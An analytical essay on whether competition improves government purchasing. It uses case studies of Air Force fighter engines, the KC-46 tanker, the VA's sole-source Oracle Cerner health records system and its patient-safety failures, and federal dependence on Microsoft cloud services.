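Pratt's contract set no durability standard. Four months after signing it, the same Air Force division ordered an engine for the B-1 bomber from GE and included a durability requirement. Durability was therefore measurable under the B-1 contract but in effect hidden under Pratt's.

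When the Air Force asked for repairs, Pratt replied that the engine met its specification and that any change was extra work at extra cost. Officials complained that when they went to discuss engineering, they met lawyers instead. They once arranged to see Pratt's engineers at an Atlanta airport hotel without telling the company's top management. Pratt had reason to be cautious, because it had lost $250 million on engines for the Boeing 747 after guaranteeing their performance. Drewes thinks the two sides may share the blame for the F100 about evenly.

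The government paid for most of the fixes. In 1980 GAO estimated that correcting the engine from 1974 to 1984 would cost about $665 million, compared with $457 million for the original development program.

### Paying for a rival

GE had lost the contests to power the F-14, F-15 and F-16, so when the government canceled the B-1 in 1977, GE had little military engine work left. It had already used its own money to build a demonstration fighter engine from B-1 engine parts, and in 1979 the Air Force gave it $79.7 million to develop the design. GAO warned in 1980 that the Air Force had no assurance that GE's engine would be more durable, ready in time or affordable.

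Pratt lobbied Congress to cut off the funding. In December 1982 it also offered the Air Force almost 2,300 engines at a fixed price, with warranties that Drewes says Pratt had refused to give in 1977 and 1978. The Air Force turned the offer down, reasoning that an actual contest would produce better terms than the prospect of one had.

The Air Force's May 1983 request for offers covered what the F100 contract had left out. The vendor would have to repair any defect in materials or workmanship for three years or 1,000 flight hours. It would also have to repair or replace any engine whose hottest parts wore out, or that lost more than 2 percent of its thrust, within eight years or 3,000 cycles. The vendor had to guarantee a limit on how often mechanics would need to remove engines between 1989 and 1995. The Air Force also demanded the technical data it needed to buy spare parts from other companies.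 Auditors had found that it paid Pratt $639.29 for a tube they valued at $12.

In February 1984 the Air Force ordered 120 engines from GE for the F-16 and 40 from Pratt for the F-15. It committed to only one year, so each company's later share would depend on its prices and on how well its engines held up. Pratt had nearly won nothing, because it had priced its offer to discourage a split. If the Air Force bought one engine fewer than the full requirement, Pratt's warranty would cost roughly three times what the Air Force expected to spend on the engines in the field.

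Congress asked whether the decision was sound. GAO's *Review of the Alternate Fighter Engine Competition* (1984) judged the two offers comparable if one company got all the work, and GE's better if the work was split. It also found that splitting the order cost more than giving it all to either company. The Air Force argued that future savings, more responsive vendors and protection against a halt in production justified the extra cost, and GAO accepted that.

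### Competition or redesign

Both new engines were much better than the old one. Camm gives these figures, which date from 1986:

| | Older F100 | GE's F110 | Improved F100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life of the hottest parts, in throttle cycles | 1,800 | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Maintenance hours per flight hour | 8.5 | 3.3–4.3 | 4.0–4.6 |
| Engine removals per 1,000 flight hours | 7.3 | 3.0–4.0 | 3.6–4.4 |
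| Support cost per flight hour | $585 | $215–315 | $285–345 |

Stall-stagnations almost disappeared as well. The engines reached their squadrons only in 1986, so these numbers can't reflect much regular service. But *Competition Saves Money and Increases Capability*, published in Air & Space Forces Magazine in 1990, reported Air Force data showing the same minimum of 4,000 cycles between overhauls of the hot parts and no remaining throttle restrictions.

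It is hard to say how much of this came from competition, because the Air Force had changed several other things. Engineers had learned to test an engine by running it through a compressed lifetime of throttle movements, without the harmless hours of cruising. The Air Force had also set up a permanent engine office in 1977, whose staff understood the new methods. Both companies started from existing engines. GE adapted its B-1 engine, which already had long-lived parts, and Pratt changed selected pieces of the F100.

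The F100 had also begun to improve without a rival. Its stall rate fell from 9 per 1,000 flying hours in early 1976 to 4.1 by the end of 1977, more than a year before GE got its contract. Pratt developed its longer-lived engine core in an improvement program that the Air Force was already paying for.

The best evidence for competition concerns how Pratt behaved. Air Force and company staff told Camm that the rivalry's main effect was to make the vendors more responsive. Contracts for complex machines need constant changes, and the Air Force now got many of them free or on better terms. Officials found that GE became less responsive after it did very well in the early orders, as one would expect if competition had been making it responsive. But nobody could give Camm quantitative evidence of the effect, and some of the officials he interviewed had run the program and had reason to think well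 of it.

The engines lasted longer because they were redesigned, and Pratt probably stopped arguing over who should pay and signed a warranty because it had a rival. The warranty seems to have helped because each company had to put a price on its own engine's future failures, which showed the Air Force what failures the company really expected. People on both projects told Camm that they would have designed the same engines without the warranty.

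Competition had limits too. Both companies earned money from spare parts, so neither was eager to make parts last, and both resisted intensive use of the new durability methods. Camm thinks competition would probably not have overcome this resistance if the Air Force's own staff had not known the methods well. The companies also learned that the Air Force valued having two suppliers too much to drop either one, so they could still do some hard bargaining.

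### Upgrade kits that could not wait for a contest

The Air Force wanted to upgrade the older F100s still in service to the new standard. It planned to buy the first 439 engine kits, with spare modules and services, from Pratt without competition for about $379.7 million over five years. A caller to a government hotline complained that other companies could supply many of the parts for less.

The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Hotline Allegation on the Procurement of F100-PW-220E Modification Kits* (1991) gives the complaint some support. The Air Force had justified the sole-source award mainly by the money the upgrade would save, but it had never compared the price with what a competitive purchase would cost. In September 1990 it changed its main reason to flight safety. A competition would take about three years, and the auditors estimated from accident records and Pratt's own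 analysis that the delay could lead to three more serious accidents, one of them probably fatal. They accepted the sole-source award for at least the first phase.

They also noticed that the Air Force had paid for only about 26 percent of the kits it had planned for the first two years. An agency that avoids competition because a repair is urgent should buy the repair promptly. Still, the accident estimate measures a risk of competition that cost studies leave out, because aircraft keep flying with a known defect while the agency compares offers.

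### The F-35 and its single engine

The Pentagon faced a similar choice over the F-35. The aircraft was expected to make up as much as 95 percent of US manned fighters by 2035, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Thinking About an "Engine War"* (2009). Both companies competing to build it had chosen Pratt's F135 engine. In 1996 Congress, worried about a monopoly, ordered the Pentagon to develop a second engine, which became the F136 from GE and Rolls-Royce. After 2005 the Pentagon stopped requesting money for the F136, but Congress kept adding it. The Congressional Research Service's *F-35 Alternate Engine Program* puts spending on the engine through 2009 at about $2.5 billion, with another $1.9 billion to $2.9 billion needed to finish it.

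Three official reviews estimated how much competition would have to cut costs to pay for a second engine. The Pentagon's cost analysts put the figure at 25 percent, the Institute for Defense Analyses at 40 percent of the cost of buying the engines, and GAO at about 12 percent. The institute forecast savings of 11 to 18 percent, so by its figures the second engine would lose money unless the Pentagon also opened decades of maintenance work to competition.

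That forecast relied partly on what had happened to prices in the F100 contest. Harrison (2012) objected in *The Effects of Competition on Defense Acquisitions* that nobody can say how much the rival saved, because nobody knows what Pratt would have charged without one.

These estimates dealt only with money. Supporters of the F136 also wanted it as insurance, since a flaw in a single engine model could ground most of the country's fighters at once. Opponents answered that such failures are very rare and that two engines would bring two sets of problems. The Pentagon canceled the F136 in 2011. Rodriguez, an Air Force colonel, attributes the decision to tight budgets.

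The F135 has had no rival since then, and its record is mixed. In 2014 an engine broke apart and set an F-35 on fire during takeoff in Florida, and the Pentagon briefly grounded the fleet. In 2021 the Air Force had around 40 F-35s without a working engine, because engine cores were wearing out faster than the depot could repair them. As with the F100, the buyer's initial specification was wrong. It allowed for far less cooling air than the aircraft's electronics needed, which made the engine run hotter and shortened its life.

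A second engine built to the same specification might have had the same cooling problem, but the Pentagon could have ordered more of that engine while Pratt's repairs lagged. Rodriguez, in *The Next Great Engine War Was Not What You Thought It Was*, also blames the lack of lasting competition for slow progress, counting only three generations of fighter engines in 40 years.

### A tanker contest that ended at the award

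The Air Force first tried to lease tankers, which refuel other aircraft in flight, from Boeing without a competition. That deal collapsed in 2004 after Darleen Druyun, a senior Air Force purchasing official, admitted that she had favored Boeing while arranging a job there. The Air Force's next tanker had plenty of competition before the award.

An open contest followed, and in February 2008 the Air Force chose Northrop Grumman and Airbus's parent company to build 179 tankers for about $35 billion. Boeing filed a bid protest, and GAO upheld it that June. The Air Force had given Northrop credit for exceeding a refueling target, although its own rules allowed no extra credit for that. It had also told Boeing that its aircraft fully met one objective, then decided otherwise without telling the company. GAO was judging whether the Air Force had followed its announced criteria, not which tanker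 was better.

For the second contest the Air Force wrote rules that were easier to defend. Each aircraft had to meet 372 mandatory requirements. Price would then decide the winner, and extra abilities would count only if the two prices were within 1 percent. Boeing won in February 2011 with the KC-46, a modified 767, under a contract that capped the government's share of development costs at $4.9 billion. Within months Boeing expected to exceed that cap by about $300 million.

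Levenson (2014), in *DoD Acquisition–To Compete or Not Compete*, used a simulation to show why this happens. Each company estimates its future costs with some error and the lowest bid wins, so the winner tends to be the company that has underestimated its costs the most. Under a fixed price, the government pays less on average than it would with a sole-source award, and the company bears the loss from its mistake. However, competition cost the government more in about a third of the simulated purchases. Levenson also warned that a company with large enough losses might fail to complete the work.

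Boeing could afford to continue, but the tanker had a serious defect. An operator steers the refueling boom, the rigid pipe that carries the fuel. On older tankers the operator looks through a window in the tail. On the KC-46 the operator sits near the cockpit and watches camera video on a screen. In some light the picture distorts distance, and the boom can scrape the other aircraft without the operator noticing.

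The Air Force accepted its first KC-46 in January 2019, knowing about the problem with its vision system. In 2020 Boeing agreed to design a replacement at its own expense and deliver it from 2023. By 2025 the expected date had slipped to 2027, and several defects in the Air Force's most serious category had not been fixed. Boeing's losses on the program had passed $7 billion, and it reported more in January 2026.

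The fixed price protected taxpayers far better than the F100 contract had, because Boeing has paid for its mistake. It has helped the crews less, and they have worked around the defect for years. Every hour of repair work costs Boeing money, and the company has had little reason to fear losing the next order over slow repairs. In July 2025 the Air Force said it planned to buy up to 75 more KC-46s without a competition.

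### Who could still change supplier

| Purchase | Rival before the award | Rival once defects appeared | Who paid for repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| F100, from 1970 | GE | None | Mostly the government |
| F100 and F110, from 1984 | Pratt and GE | Pratt and GE | The vendor, within the warranty |
| F-35 engine | Only in the earlier contest for the F-22's engine | None after 2011 | Mostly the government |
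| KC-46 tanker | Airbus | None under contract | Boeing, for the vision system |

Only the divided engine orders let the Air Force move work to another supplier without starting again, and even they took years to arrange. GE got its development contract in 1979, and its engines reached a fighter squadron in late 1986. The government spent about $330 million developing the F110 and $227 million on the improved F100. The F110 cost far less than the $1.5 billion that Camm gives as usual for a new engine, because GE already had a suitable core from the B-1.

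Having another manufacturer in the market is not enough to give a buyer a strong threat to leave. Airbus tankers were flying with other air forces while Boeing's KC-46 struggled. But the Air Force would have needed a new contest, new training and new maintenance arrangements to use them, so Boeing knew the threat was weak.

### Studies of many weapons programs

McElroy and Kamp (2021), in *Microeconomics, Competition, and Major Defense Acquisition Program Cost*, studied large US weapons purchases using data from 2003 to 2019. They describe the sample as 63 contracts in one place and 36 programs in another. Programs drew more bids when companies had built competing prototypes and when the Pentagon used full and open competition. More bids were not associated with smaller cost overruns, a result similar to that for the Pentagon's small contracts. McElroy and Kamp think this is because four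 companies made between 72 and 94 percent of the sales each year, and a few large firms facing one buyer have little reason to start a price war.

A sample this small could easily miss a real effect, so the result doesn't fully support their claim that competition fails to control costs. In one exception, full and open competition was associated with a lower total cost per weapon. They attribute this to cheaper military construction but did not test that directly. McElroy works for Northrop Grumman, a contractor with an interest in how the Pentagon buys. The study measures only cost, so a program that bought a more reliable engine for the same money would show no gain.

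Harrison, of the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments (CSBA), a defense think tank, reached a similar conclusion from a model. In it, an imaginary weapon costs $2,000 to develop and $1,000 for the first unit, and the unit cost falls by 15 percent each time output doubles. One company can develop the weapon and build 100 units for $46,372, or $50,809 with a 10 percent profit on production. Two companies that each develop it and build 50 units would spend about $56,200 before any profit, so lower profits alone can't make up the difference.

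A rival can therefore pay for itself only by making the vendors more efficient or the product better. Harrison's model leaves out innovation and the risk of relying on one supplier, which were among the Air Force's main reasons for wanting a second engine. It also limits a sole supplier's profit to 10 percent, so it can't account for prices like $639 for a tube.

Malloy and Young, two Army officers at the Naval Postgraduate School, found opposing evidence in *Implications of Early Vendor Down-Select in Defense Acquisition Programs* (2024). They compared programs that chose one vendor early with programs that kept several vendors for longer. The programs that chose early were more likely to go over budget, run late and get weaker performance.

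Malloy and Young looked at how long rivals stayed in the program, whereas McElroy and Kamp counted bids for a single contract. Malloy and Young's measure is closer to what helped the Air Force with its engines. But their cases can't show whether settling on one vendor early causes overruns, because the Pentagon is most likely to do so when a weapon is too expensive for it to fund two development teams, and such weapons are probably the most likely to run over budget anyway.

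## Electronic health records bought with and without competition

Weapons programs differ so much from one another that it is hard to isolate the effect of competition. Hospital software allows a closer comparison because two US departments bought the same electronic health record system, one after a competition and the other without one. Hospital staff use the system to keep patients' histories, order tests and prescribe drugs. It was made by Cerner, which Oracle bought in 2022 and renamed Oracle Health.

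### One contest, two buyers

The Defense Department bought first. In 2015, after a competition, it chose the contractor Leidos to deliver a system made mostly of Cerner's commercial software, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2018). The military called the system MHS GENESIS.

By June 2017, the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals and clinics for former service members, had spent nearly two decades trying to modernize its own records. That month its secretary, David Shulkin, announced that VA would negotiate with Cerner alone. He invoked the public-interest exception to competition by signing a "Determination and Findings."

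One reason Shulkin gave, in a statement VA published, was that veterans could not wait as long as the Pentagon's purchase had taken, about 26 months from first requirements to award. His other reason was that a record system shared with the military would hold a person's whole history, from enlistment to old age. When reporters asked whether VA had done a cost-benefit analysis, he answered that this was essentially the most cost-effective choice, according to KFF Health News' *VA To Ditch Antiquated Electronic Records System*, a roundup of press coverage. He offered "no guarantees" about the rollout but expected the military's experience to help.

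The argument for sharing a system with the military was stronger than the argument about saving time. No rival could have offered the military's system unless the Pentagon had changed vendors too, so a competition that gave enough weight to sharing a system would have had only one possible winner. VA saved at most about 15 months compared with the Pentagon's timetable, because it signed the contract in May 2018, eleven months after the announcement. The first VA hospital didn't start using the software until October 2020.

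VA used those eleven months to bargain. Mitre, a nonprofit research organization, reviewed how well the system would exchange data with other systems and made 51 recommendations. ExecutiveGov's *David Shulkin* reports that VA was writing them into the contract, and that Shulkin told a House subcommittee he would not sign any deal that let the vendor block information. An agency can win good terms from a single vendor if it knows what to ask for. VA asked for much less on what should happen if the system failed.

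### CliniComp's lawsuit

CliniComp, a smaller company that already sold health record systems to some VA and military hospitals, sued in 2017 to stop the award. It raised eight separate challenges, according to Midpage's summary of the case, *Clinicomp International, Inc. v. United States*. One was that VA had used the public-interest exception to make up for its own poor planning. FedScoop reported at the time that CliniComp also argued VA could run an accelerated competition in the six to eight months it expected to spend negotiating with Cerner. The company added that VA should pay several vendors to develop systems because the project was risky.

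The Court of Federal Claims dismissed the case because CliniComp lacked standing, the legal right to bring it. A company that challenges a purchase must show it is an actual or prospective bidder with a direct economic interest in the contract. VA planned to install the system at about 1,600 sites in 48 phases, at a cost of billions of dollars, and CliniComp had not shown it had the experience to compete for work like that. The Federal Circuit upheld the dismissal in *CliniComp International, Inc. v. United States* (2018).

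The case therefore ended without the appeals court ruling on whether the justification was sound. The requirement also means that the larger an agency makes a contract, the fewer companies can object when the agency awards it without competition.

### What testers found at the first military sites

The military began using its system, MHS GENESIS, in 2017 at a few sites in Washington State. The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) tests new systems with the people who will use them. In April 2018, DOT&E (2018) called MHS GENESIS "neither operationally effective nor operationally suitable". Too little of it worked for staff to manage and document patient care. Users gave it an average usability score of 37 out of 100, where 70 is acceptable. The first three sites produced 209 incident reports, of which the program had closed 118 by the time of DOT&E's annual report.

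The testers recommended delaying further installations until the program had fixed the problems. The program's managers disagreed with the verdict, according to IEEE Spectrum's *The U.S. Defense Department's Deeply Flawed Electronic Health Records Program*. VA signed its own contract for the same software the next month.

The military's system improved slowly. In 2020 DOT&E found that users could complete 78 percent of the measures it tested, and that the system worked for basic operations in ordinary clinics but not in some specialties. The overall rating was still "not suitable", and Congress ordered a separate check of how the military was training staff and managing the change.

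So the competition had not produced software that was ready for hospitals. The independent tests exposed the faults early, but such tests are part of how the Pentagon runs large programs, and it could have run them after a sole-source award too.

### Orders in an unseen queue

VA's first site was the Mann-Grandstaff medical center in Spokane, Washington, which switched to the new software on October 24, 2020. Four days later a staff member reported that orders were going missing.

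Doctors using the system picked a destination for each order, such as a laboratory or a specialist clinic, from a drop-down menu. The menu included some destinations the system could not deliver to. When a doctor picked one, the software accepted the signature, showed the order as complete and sent it to a holding area called the unknown queue, which staff didn't know existed. VA's old software would have alerted the doctor and refused the signature.

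*The New Electronic Health Record's Unknown Queue Caused Multiple Events* (2022), a review by the VA's Office of Inspector General, found that the system had failed to deliver more than 11,000 orders by June 2021. VA clinicians assessed 1,286 events and classified 149 as harmful to patients, rating two as major, 52 as moderate and 95 as minor. In one of the major cases, a homeless patient at risk of suicide never got the follow-up psychiatric appointment that a clinician had ordered. The patient later called a crisis line with a razor in hand and was admitted to a psychiatric hospital. Some serious lapses were rated minor, including one in which a patient with uncontrolled diabetes waited 14 months for an appointment.

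VA's deputy secretary disputed the findings, blaming mainly human error. He said that Cerner and VA had developed the queue together and that 77 percent of the orders were radiology studies that should not have counted as unfilled. The inspector general found no evidence that Cerner had given VA usable information about the queue before launch, and replied that radiology staff still had to check each of those orders. In June 2022 the head of the program told the inspectors that the problem was under control, with about 28 orders in the queue on average, but the inspectors had found 522 that morning.

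The deputy secretary also wanted a comparison with unfilled orders under the old system. The inspector general rejected this, but without the comparison, the 149 cases are a count of harm from this fault and don't show whether patients were worse off overall. The old system probably had close to zero such cases, since it did not let doctors sign an invalid order.

The flaw is an example of hidden quality. Every version of Cerner's software included an optional unknown queue, and users had mentioned it on a Cerner help forum as early as 2014, a year before the Pentagon's contest. The military's version had the queue switched off until May 2020, which led the inspector general to ask what had happened to undeliverable orders before then.

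Other faults also reached patients. In VA OIG (2022), the inspector general told Congress that VA had linked 1,134 patient safety events to the new system by May 2022. That figure counts reports, and many of the events may have caused no injury. At least one patient died. After this patient missed an appointment in Ohio in 2022, a software error kept the case off the list that staff used for rescheduling. The patient died of an accidental overdose about seven weeks later, and the inspector general concluded that the error had contributed to the death, as EHRIntelligence's *OIG* reports.

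### Outages and the pause

The system was also unreliable. VA OIG's *VA Needs to Strengthen Controls to Address Electronic Health Record System* (2024) counts 826 major incidents between October 2020 and March 2024, lasting 1,909 hours in total. In most of them, one or more functions failed while the rest kept working. Only 27 included a complete outage, and those outages lasted about 93 hours altogether. The vendor was responsible for 654 of the incidents and VA for the other 172.

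Many of these incidents came from careless changes. In March 2022 a system change disrupted the Spokane hospital for 27 hours, and many patients had to reschedule appointments. Eleven days later an update with a stray special character corrupted the login credentials of 872 users. Two months after that, a security certificate expired because nobody had added it to the tool that tracks expiry dates, and parts of the system failed at three sites for five hours.

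VA was itself poorly prepared for outages. Its backup viewer showed only the past seven days of a patient's record, which is little help at an outpatient clinic, and VA did not sign national instructions for working without the system until May 2024. The auditors could not tell how many patients the outages had harmed, because VA had no formal way to link a safety report to a particular incident.

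VA halted planned installations in July 2022 and announced a full reset in April 2023, with five sites using the system.

### What the contract let VA collect

The inspector general traced much of the trouble with outages to the May 2018 contract, which did not define a major incident until VA added a definition two years later. The contract required the vendor to act "immediately" when something failed, but set no clear deadline for telling VA. VA did no continuous monitoring of its own and relied on the vendor's data to learn how long an incident had lasted.

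The contract provided for credits, which the vendor pays when it misses a target. By 2022 the company had paid back about $325,000 of the $4.4 billion it had received, according to *VA Signs New, Tougher Contract with Company Handling Faulty Electronic Health Records* (2023), or roughly $74 for every million dollars.

VA got better terms in May 2023, when the first five years of the contract were running out and it had just stopped the rollout. The new deal split the original five-year option into five one-year terms, as FedScoop reported, and included 28 performance measures and larger credits. VA said the new terms would have brought in about 30 times as much money for the past outages. Thirty times $325,000 is a little under $10 million, or about 0.2 percent of what VA had paid. Credits of that size could embarrass Oracle, but they would hardly change its costs.

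VA declined to share details of the 28 measures, according to The Spokesman-Review's *VA, Oracle Cerner agree on modified contract for troubled computer system*, so outsiders can't easily judge the terms. Oracle credited VA more money in the first year of the new contract than it had before. But in September 2024 the inspector general found that VA still had no formal procedure for checking the performance figures or the credits owed.

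A one-year term is supposed to make a vendor worry about losing the next year's work. That threat was weaker for Cerner because VA had chosen it without competition in order to share a system with the military. No other vendor could supply that, so switching would have meant giving up the purpose of the project. VA still used the yearly renewals to renegotiate.

### The rollout in 2026

VA restarted the rollout in April 2026 at four Michigan hospitals and reached 13 new sites within six months, after taking more than three years to reach the first six. It plans 26 more in 2027, according to GAO's November 2026 testimony, *VA Electronic Health Record Modernization*. VA officials told GAO that the Michigan hospitals were generally meeting their performance targets, but a survey of users was not finished, and VA had not fully carried out 11 of GAO's 18 past recommendations. An association of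 VA doctors and dentists wants a pause until independent reviewers have checked patient safety, according to Graham (2026), *VA physicians’ and dentists’ association urges pause in new health record system*. So far the evidence that the system has become safer comes mostly from VA and Oracle.

Costs have also risen steeply. Washington Technology's *VA boosts EHR modernization contract with Oracle by $17B* (2026) reports that in August 2026 VA raised the contract's ceiling from just under $10 billion to about $27 billion and planned three more one-year periods. MeriTalk's *VA Increases EHRM Contract Ceiling to Nearly $27B* found that the first public notice had the amounts blacked out. Members of Congress from both parties were furious, and a House committee voted unanimously to subpoena Oracle.

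In 2022 Mike Sicilia, now Oracle's co-chief executive, told senators that the company would absorb the cost of fixing performance and workflow problems above the original ceiling of its contract for VA's health record system (Will, 2026, *Inside the bipartisan backlash to the $27 billion VA-Oracle EHRM contract*). Oracle now says that the promise covered only the work in the contract at the time, and that VA has since asked for much more. According to Oracle, the system must now support 26.1 million veterans' records instead of 8 million, and the company has kept maintenance work that VA was supposed to take over. Oracle attributes about $6 billion of the contract increase to installing the system and $4 billion to sustaining it (Will, 2026, *Oracle breakdown of VA EHRM contract increase released by House panel*).

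Some of this is surely real growth in the work. But VA has no second vendor whose price it could compare with Oracle's, and in its contracting documents it blames unexpected complexity and customization at individual sites, which are harder to count as new requests. The estimates for the whole program are also uncertain. The original was $16 billion, and Oliverio (2026) reports in *VA raised Oracle’s contract cap to $27B* that auditors were still waiting in November for the records behind VA's latest estimate of $56.5 billion.

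About $600 million of the contract's increase is for newer technology, including an AI agent for clinicians. Oracle says that VA tried the agent at several medical centers for several months at no charge, then decided to include it in future installations. VA bought the agent as an addition to Oracle's contract, so the trial tested whether it was worth having, and VA did not consider rival products.

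### How far the comparison goes

| | Defense Department | Veterans Affairs |
|---|---|---|
| How it bought | Contest, 2015 | Sole-source award, 2018 |
| Prime contractor | Leidos, with Cerner's software | Cerner |
| First sites | 2017 | 2020 |
| Early record | Failed its 2018 operational test | 149 harmful events from one fault, hundreds of major incidents |
| Who found the faults | Independent testers, then users | Users, then VA safety staff and the inspector general |

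The two purchases can't show whether competition selects safer software, because VA bought the product that had won the Pentagon's competition. If anything, they show that one competition can determine what a second buyer chooses, even when that buyer holds no competition of its own and its needs play no part in the scoring.

The departments also differ greatly. According to DOT&E, the Pentagon planned its system for 153,000 staff and 9.4 million patients. Many of those patients are young and healthy, while VA treats older people with more chronic and mental illness, at more than a thousand outpatient sites. VA's doctors were also leaving software the department had used for decades. Oracle says that earlier VA leaders approved highly localized designs and then changed course. Oracle has an interest in saying so, but VA's documents also mention extensive customization. VA would probably have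 struggled with any vendor because it had so many separate ways of working.

The safety records also measure different things. The Pentagon's testers watched staff do their daily work, while VA's figures come from incident logs and reviews of what happened to patients. VA's inspector general passed its findings about the unknown queue to its Pentagon counterpart because the same software could have put military patients at risk. A higher count of harm at VA may be partly due to VA looking harder for it.

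The departments' responses to early problems are more telling. The Pentagon postponed testing at its fourth site for some months to improve the system, but later carried on with software that its testers still rated unsuitable. VA's safety team sent people to Spokane in 2021, listed 60 safety concerns and ranked the unknown queue among the three worst. Senior officials knew by the end of that year that the queue had harmed patients, but VA installed the system at four more sites in the first half of 2022 before stopping.

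Competition might have helped VA before it signed the contract. VA would have had to write down its reliability requirements, and a vendor facing a rival might have accepted stiffer penalties to win. Competition would not have helped much after the signing, when the orders went missing, unless VA had kept a second vendor ready, as CliniComp suggested and as the Air Force did with its engines.

VA's only alternative was its old software, which still ran at most of its hospitals. This allowed it to stop the rollout in 2023 and get a better contract a month later. But VA is losing that alternative as it moves 26 more sites a year to the new software, out of a network of 164 medical facilities according to Washington Technology's *VA deploys new EHR at 3 Indiana-based medical facilities* (2026).

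## Microsoft and the security of government cloud services

VA depended on Oracle because it wanted the system the military already had. Much of the federal government came to depend on Microsoft more gradually, and a free offer made it expensive to leave.

Agencies now run most of their email and office software in the cloud, where a company operates it in its own data centers and agency staff use it over the internet. An agency can test whether its email works, but it can't inspect the data center or read the code, so it can't observe most of the security it pays for.

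### How free upgrades became paid ones

Microsoft sells its office software to agencies in tiers. In 2020 many federal employees had the G3 license. The G5 license added advanced security tools, including detailed logs of mailbox activity, at a retail price nearly 60 percent higher. Microsoft's salespeople had tried to sell G5 for years without much success, because agencies already bought similar tools from other companies.

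In late 2020 investigators discovered that Russian hackers had stolen data from several agencies in the SolarWinds attack, partly by exploiting a flaw in a Microsoft product. Members of Congress asked Microsoft's president why the company charged extra for basic security. He replied that everything Microsoft does, other than philanthropy, "is designed to generate a return." The White House then asked technology companies for commitments it could announce at a summit in August 2021, and Microsoft promised $150 million in technical services.

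ProPublica, a nonprofit news organization, reported in 2024 on what followed, based on interviews with eight former Microsoft employees who had worked on the offer. The administration had wanted agencies' existing licenses to include the advanced tools. Microsoft would not give them away permanently, but it offered them free for up to a year. An earlier free trial of a single logging tool had attracted few agencies, partly because installing software and retraining staff takes effort. This time Microsoft sent consultants to do that work inside the agencies. Salespeople also advised officials to save money by dropping rival security products that G5 duplicated.

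When the free period ended, an agency could pay for G5 or go back to the rival tools it had used before. Suppose, with invented figures, that the rival tools cost $40 per user each year, G5 adds $60 to the license, and moving back would cost $150 per user for reinstalling, retraining and signing new contracts.

| Cost per user over five years | Rival tools | G5 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the free offer | $200 | $300 |
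| After the free year | $350 | $300 |

The rival tools are still cheaper every year, but the agency now saves $50 by staying with Microsoft. Microsoft could therefore raise the price by almost $50, or let the service get worse by an equivalent amount, before the agency would gain by leaving.

According to the former salespeople, all the Defense Department customers that took the offer, including every military branch, started paying for G5 when they renewed in 2022 and 2023. Many civilian agencies did too. Some of the former employees said this had been the aim from the start, and that a Microsoft vice president had asked for forecasts of which customers would convert. Most of them spoke anonymously, and one who gave his name, Karan Sondhi, now works for a competitor.

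Microsoft says that it acted at the administration's request, that agencies were free to choose other vendors, and that they kept G5 because it performed well. The Defense Department says it tested several vendors' products and that the upgrade was crucial to its security goals. Speed also mattered, because an ordinary competition can take years, and Microsoft's sales teams told customers that they "should not have to wait to be secure until they can procure".

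But the government held no competition. Microsoft provided the consultants under agreements for unpaid services and gave away the software as a 100 percent discount on existing contracts. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, told ProPublica that the free services let the government bypass competition and tied it to the vendor for later purchases. Another lawyer thought the offer might break the federal rule against gratuities, though he knew of no case that had applied the rule this way. Android Authority's *Microsoft faces FTC investigation for reeling in federal contracts with freebies* (2024) reported that the Federal Trade Commission had opened an investigation into Microsoft's bundling. Microsoft denied wrongdoing. AI companies have since made agencies similar offers, some for $1.

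### The stolen signing key

In May and June 2023 a hacking group linked to the Chinese government broke into the Microsoft email accounts of 22 organizations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China. The hackers downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The best account is the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of government and industry experts that investigated major cyberattacks for the Department of Homeland Security.

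When someone signs in to an online service, the service issues a token, a piece of data that proves who they are, and signs it with a secret key. Anyone who has the key can forge tokens. The hackers had a key that Microsoft created in 2016 and had planned to retire in March 2021. Microsoft used to replace such keys by hand, but it stopped in 2021 after a large outage and hadn't built an automatic system to take over. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a flaw made Microsoft's business email accept it too, so the hackers could get into essentially any account on the service worldwide.

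The State Department discovered the intrusion, which Microsoft had missed, through an alert its security staff had written to watch a log of mailbox access. The log came only with the more expensive G5 license, which State had bought. The Commerce Department had not bought G5, so it couldn't look back at what the hackers had done. Microsoft switched on the logging after the attack, but the new logs recorded only what happened from then on. British investigators had the same problem. Agencies on the cheaper license were therefore less likely to detect a failure by Microsoft.

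The Board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's "security culture was inadequate". It based this partly on a comparison with other large cloud companies, which had controls that could have blocked or detected the attack. Google, for example, keeps a record of the tokens it issues wherever possible, so a forged token would have no matching record. Amazon's signing keys authorize only one specific action at a time.

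Microsoft also gave the public a wrong explanation. In September 2023 it announced how the hackers had probably obtained the key. It soon found that it had no evidence for this, but it corrected the announcement only in March 2024, after repeated questions from the Board. It still didn't know how the hackers had stolen the key.

Having several companies in the market helped the Board, which could compare Microsoft with Google, Amazon and Oracle. It didn't help the agencies before the breach, because they couldn't see how each company handled its keys, and moving their email would have been a huge job even if they had known. The comparison can't show which company is safest overall, because the Board examined Microsoft after a breach but interviewed the others about their practices.

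Microsoft revoked the key and fixed the flaw within about three weeks of the State Department's warning. It also made some detailed logs available at no extra charge, and in November 2023 it announced a security program called the Secure Future Initiative. Rob Joyce, a member of the Board, wrote in *Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024) that he had seen Microsoft make a significant effort to improve its foundations. But in January 2024 Microsoft disclosed that Russian hackers had read some of its corporate email.

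### Approval for a product already in use

The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), a small office in the General Services Administration, reviews cloud services against common security standards. Agencies can rely on its approval instead of each inspecting a service from scratch. In 2026 ProPublica published an account of FedRAMP's review of GCC High, a version of Microsoft's cloud office software for sensitive government data.

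The Justice Department evaluated GCC High itself and adopted it in early 2020. FedRAMP began its review that April and asked for diagrams showing where data is encrypted as it moves between servers. Reviewers said that Amazon and Google routinely supplied such diagrams, but that Microsoft's were never detailed enough. After 480 hours of work and 18 technical sessions, FedRAMP ended the review in October 2023 and told Microsoft to start again.

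By then other agencies and defense contractors were using the product, because the rules allowed agencies to deploy it during the review. The Justice Department sided with Microsoft. In 2024 a new FedRAMP team reviewed GCC High again and reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". It still approved the product on December 26, 2024, with conditions and a warning to agencies about unknown risks. One reason it recorded was that refusal would affect the agencies already using the product.

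Lock-in had weakened the government's security reviewers as well as its buyers, because refusing to approve a Microsoft service would have hurt the agencies sooner than it hurt Microsoft.

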